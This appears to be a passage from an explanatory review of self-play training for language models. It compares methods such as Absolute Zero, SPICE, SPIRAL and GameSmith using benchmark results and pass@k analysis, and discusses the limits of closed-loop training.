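The paper calls these designs necessary, but it neither proves this nor trains a system that meets all three conditions. Its experiments estimate how much learnable information there is in the kinds of tasks Absolute Zero uses by training an observer model on them. The estimate is the sum of the observer's errors on each token when it first sees that token, minus the fully trained observer's total error on the same tokens.

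Tasks in which the solver writes a program from examples contained much more learnable information than the other two types. The amount that observers extracted increased with their size at first, but the largest extracted less, perhaps because they memorised the data. Over many rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information rose and fell sharply instead of growing. The researchers see this as evidence that rewards alone can't sustain the loop.

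This conclusion seems too strong, because a solver can keep improving if each round contains something useful to learn, even if no round contains more than the last. Liu, Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that learnable structure isn't always useful for the task, and that epiplexity is a recent measure that hasn't been validated much.

The verifier can also contain knowledge that the model lacks. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compares ways of searching for a hidden rule. A system that trained on its own conclusions barely improved, although it was always consistent with the evidence it had accepted. Another system chose informative queries and used an independent verifier to check the results. It found the rule every time, in about five cycles on average.

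When a model verifies its own answers, its judgement limits how much it can improve. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 4B model trained this way improved by about 10 percent on logic puzzles with definite answers. When it trained on open-ended prompts instead, it gained only 1.6 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper suggests that the model may not have reliably recognised flawed solutions to those prompts.

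### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher score doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or become more reliable at problems it could already solve. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the original model has a 10 percent chance on each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90 percent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four:

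| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but it can solve fewer problems.

Chae and colleagues ran this test on Absolute Zero's 3B and 7B coder models, with up to 512 attempts at programming problems and 2,048 at AIME problems. The trained models did better than the original models with few attempts but worse with many. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play removed abilities, but it also gives no sign that self-play added any.

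Chae and colleagues also give a formal argument that training can't produce solutions that the original model gives zero probability. This is true but rules out little, because a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. Training can still make a practically impossible problem solvable by making the model more reliable at small steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5. It finds the proof about once in a million attempts, so 2,048 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on other problems raises the probability to 0.9 per step, the model finds the proof in about 12 percent of attempts.

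When k is large, lucky guesses can also inflate the score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have an 87 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 2,048 attempts. Models don't guess evenly, but some of their late successes probably come from wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

Results from ordinary reinforcement learning are mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a 14B Qwen model before and after training on mathematics and code:

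| Benchmark | 1 attempt, before and after | 1,024 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 88.1 | 97.8 → 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 44.4 | 90.0 → 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 31.2 | 76.7 → 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 31.6 | 63.1 → 60.5 |

Training greatly improved results on every benchmark when the model had one attempt at each problem. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model did better than the original only on AIME 2025, where it solved four more of the 30 problems.

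Some experiments come closer to closed-loop training. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained models on their own verified programs. The original model overtook the trained one at large k in every run.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its 4B model proposed its own problems, labeled them with a code interpreter, and roughly doubled its accuracy on a fresh exam. In one series of Python experiments, the first two generations made large gains on problems that the original model had essentially never solved. The first gained 49 problems and lost 7, and the second gained 83 and lost 8. The third gained 59 and lost 50, which could easily be chance. An earlier version of the experiment had overstated its gains because the models had mostly adapted to how the researchers asked the questions.

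A closed loop can sometimes train a model to solve problems it couldn't practically solve before, but the gains often stop after a few rounds. This resembles the plateau in theorem proving, where a solver runs out of new statements it can prove.

### Problems from documents the solver can't see

*SPICE*, from researchers at Meta, brings in outside information through a collection of 20,000 web documents on mathematics and general reasoning. One model plays both roles:

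1. As proposer, it reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The question has either four options or a short free-form answer.
2. As solver, it answers eight times without seeing the passage.
3. The solver earns 1 for each answer that matches the proposer's. With a solve rate of s, the proposer earns exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)²/0.02), or −0.1 for an invalid question.

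The proposer's reward is 1 when the solver is right half the time, 0.82 when it is right a quarter of the time and 0.04 when it always fails. A question about an obscure fact can therefore earn 0.82 if the solver guesses evenly among four options. The answer stays the same on every attempt, unlike a randomly drawn card, so the solver could learn it from lucky guesses. But the solver practises each question only briefly, so it probably won't memorise many facts this way.

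In the paper's example, the questions also come to depend less on isolated facts. Early in training, the proposer was given a passage about eclipses and generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, from the same passage, it generated a question about how far away a Sun-sized star would have to be for a given moon to cover it exactly. The solver could calculate this with similar triangles if it had the Sun's diameter. The passage supplied a topic and a way to check the answer, but the question mostly trained the solver to derive a result.

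The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks. In the column headed "Fixed 32B proposer", a 32B model that didn't train wrote the questions:

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B proposer | Self-play with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
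| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

Self-play with documents had the highest average for every model. In a separate comparison on the 4B model, self-play reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Self-play alone improved the model by about five points, and the documents added about three more.

The choice of reward mattered as much. With the same documents but Absolute Zero's proposer reward, the 4B model scored 40.7 instead of 44.9. But the best reward apparently depends on the rest of the system. Chae and colleagues found the opposite in Absolute Zero itself, where a reward that peaked at a solve rate of one half lowered validation accuracy by 2 percent.

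The subject of the documents also mattered. Mathematics documents alone gave average scores of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while documents on general reasoning gave 44.4 and 37.0. The solver may have picked up knowledge from the documents, or it may have got better at the topics it practised.

*SCOPE* (2026) extends the idea to open-ended tasks. The proposer and a judge read a document and write a task with a marking guide. The solver sees only the task and has to find the missing information itself. Outside documents can keep supplying facts, but someone has to provide them, and their errors can end up in the marking guide.

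### Returning to real games

Another approach is to train models on zero-sum games, where self-play works well, in the hope that the skills carry over to mathematics. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a form of poker with three cards. One model plays both sides, and the rules decide the winner. The players don't set problems, so neither can win by setting an impossible one.

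The two sides of a game may have unequal chances, for example because one moves first. The system therefore keeps a running average, b, of the results for each side of each game, and subtracts it from each result R to get the advantage, R − b. If the first player averages 0.4, a win (+1) counts as +0.6 and a loss (−1) as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves.

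After 400 steps of self-play training, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score over eight benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A model trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7. Training against fixed opponents also did worse than self-play. Against a Gemini model, the learner's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, and its gains levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the win rate stayed close to 50 percent.

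Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits of reasoning. A poker player may list the possible cases before choosing a move, and the same habit helps with an equation. They used GPT-4.1 to look for these habits and found case-by-case analysis in 72 percent of late game records and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 percent of the game records but only 28 percent of the solutions.

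This is plausible, and there is independent evidence of such transfer. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training only on logic puzzles raised a model's success on hard olympiad problems from 16 to 36 percent with 32 attempts. But games helped much less for models that had already received more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 1.4. Much of the gain in base models may therefore come from learning to reason at length, which other kinds of training also teach.

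*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later reran the original code on Qwen3-4B-Base and found a smaller gain. Scores on the same eight benchmarks average 33.1 before training and 37.5 after it, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. The AIME 2024 score didn't change, and the score on AMC 2023, another competition, fell from 50 to 45. Feng and colleagues were testing a rival method, in which GPT-4 rewarded reasoning that seemed useful outside the game, so they had no special reason to tune the original. The competition tests are also so short that a few problems make a large difference to the score. Still, the result suggests that the original gain isn't easy to reproduce.

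Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, first had each model imitate a 32B teacher that played the three games against itself. They then applied the self-play method from *SPIRAL*. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | After imitating the teacher | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
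| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Self-play added only 0.2 to 1.9 points, while imitating a larger teacher model added far more for three of the four models. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of self-play, which came after imitation and had less room to improve the score. But imitation brought in knowledge from the teacher, so most of the total gain came from outside the loop.

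Three small games also offer little variety. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so they learn nothing more from playing. Li, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 26 new games inside fixed templates that controlled the rewards and the hidden information. A second model programmed each game independently from the same description, and the system rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results. With the same number of training examples, training on 23 kinds of game gave an average of 63.5, compared with 59.1 for four kinds. Self-play on the larger collection, with improved advantage estimation, raised the 4B model from 62.5 to 64.9 but still added only 0.3 points for GLM.

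### Starting from nothing

All these language models had already been trained on large amounts of human text, so it is hard to know what self-play contributed. Cowsik and colleagues avoided this problem by starting both networks from random weights. The proposer, called the "generator", writes programs in a minimal programming language that can express any computation. Each program produces a sequence of bytes, and the solver, called the "learner", is trained to predict each next byte. Every program runs, so the system needs neither a gate nor an answer key.

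They decided against a difficulty reward, because a program can make any sequence hard to predict by adding random bytes. They instead compared g, the gradient of the learner's error on the new sequence, with Δ, the change in the learner's weights since the halfway point of training so far. Apart from a scaling of each weight, the reward is

r = |g · Δ|

A sequence the learner has mastered produces a gradient near zero. Random bytes can produce a large gradient, but that gradient shouldn't line up with the direction the learner has been moving. A program gets the most reward when its output builds on structure the learner has recently learned.

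The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA without training it on any of them. Its prediction error fell steadily as they used more computation for self-play. It also learned simple tasks from examples in its input, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers.

The learner improved much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random from the same language instead of using the trained generator. The trained generator had written programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while 164 million random programs included none. Artificial grammars designed by people worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

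Cowsik and colleagues describe the limit with a formula for the learner's error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information it has received and D_u the amount of universal structure. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of all three, and the other letters are constants. Self-play increases only D_u, so the D_u term can shrink toward zero while the D_c term stays the same. The error therefore levels off higher than it would with natural data. The formula is a proposed explanation, and the experiments don't measure D_c and D_u separately.

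This is strong evidence that a closed loop can produce useful structure from almost nothing. But the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and predicting bytes slightly better is far from proving theorems. The loop also wasn't completely closed, because the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

### What developers have disclosed

It is unclear how much the strongest current models depend on self-play. Ornith has disclosed that it used task generation in training Ornith 1.5. *SPICE*, a paper by Meta researchers, reports tests on small open models from other developers and doesn't describe how Meta trains its products. Self-play SWE-RL was also a research experiment, and AlphaProof is a specialised theorem prover.

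OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have said publicly whether they trained their main 2026 models with a proposer rewarded according to a solver's results. The models' strong results in mathematics and programming don't settle the question, because human-written problems, fixed problem generators or more computation could also have produced them.
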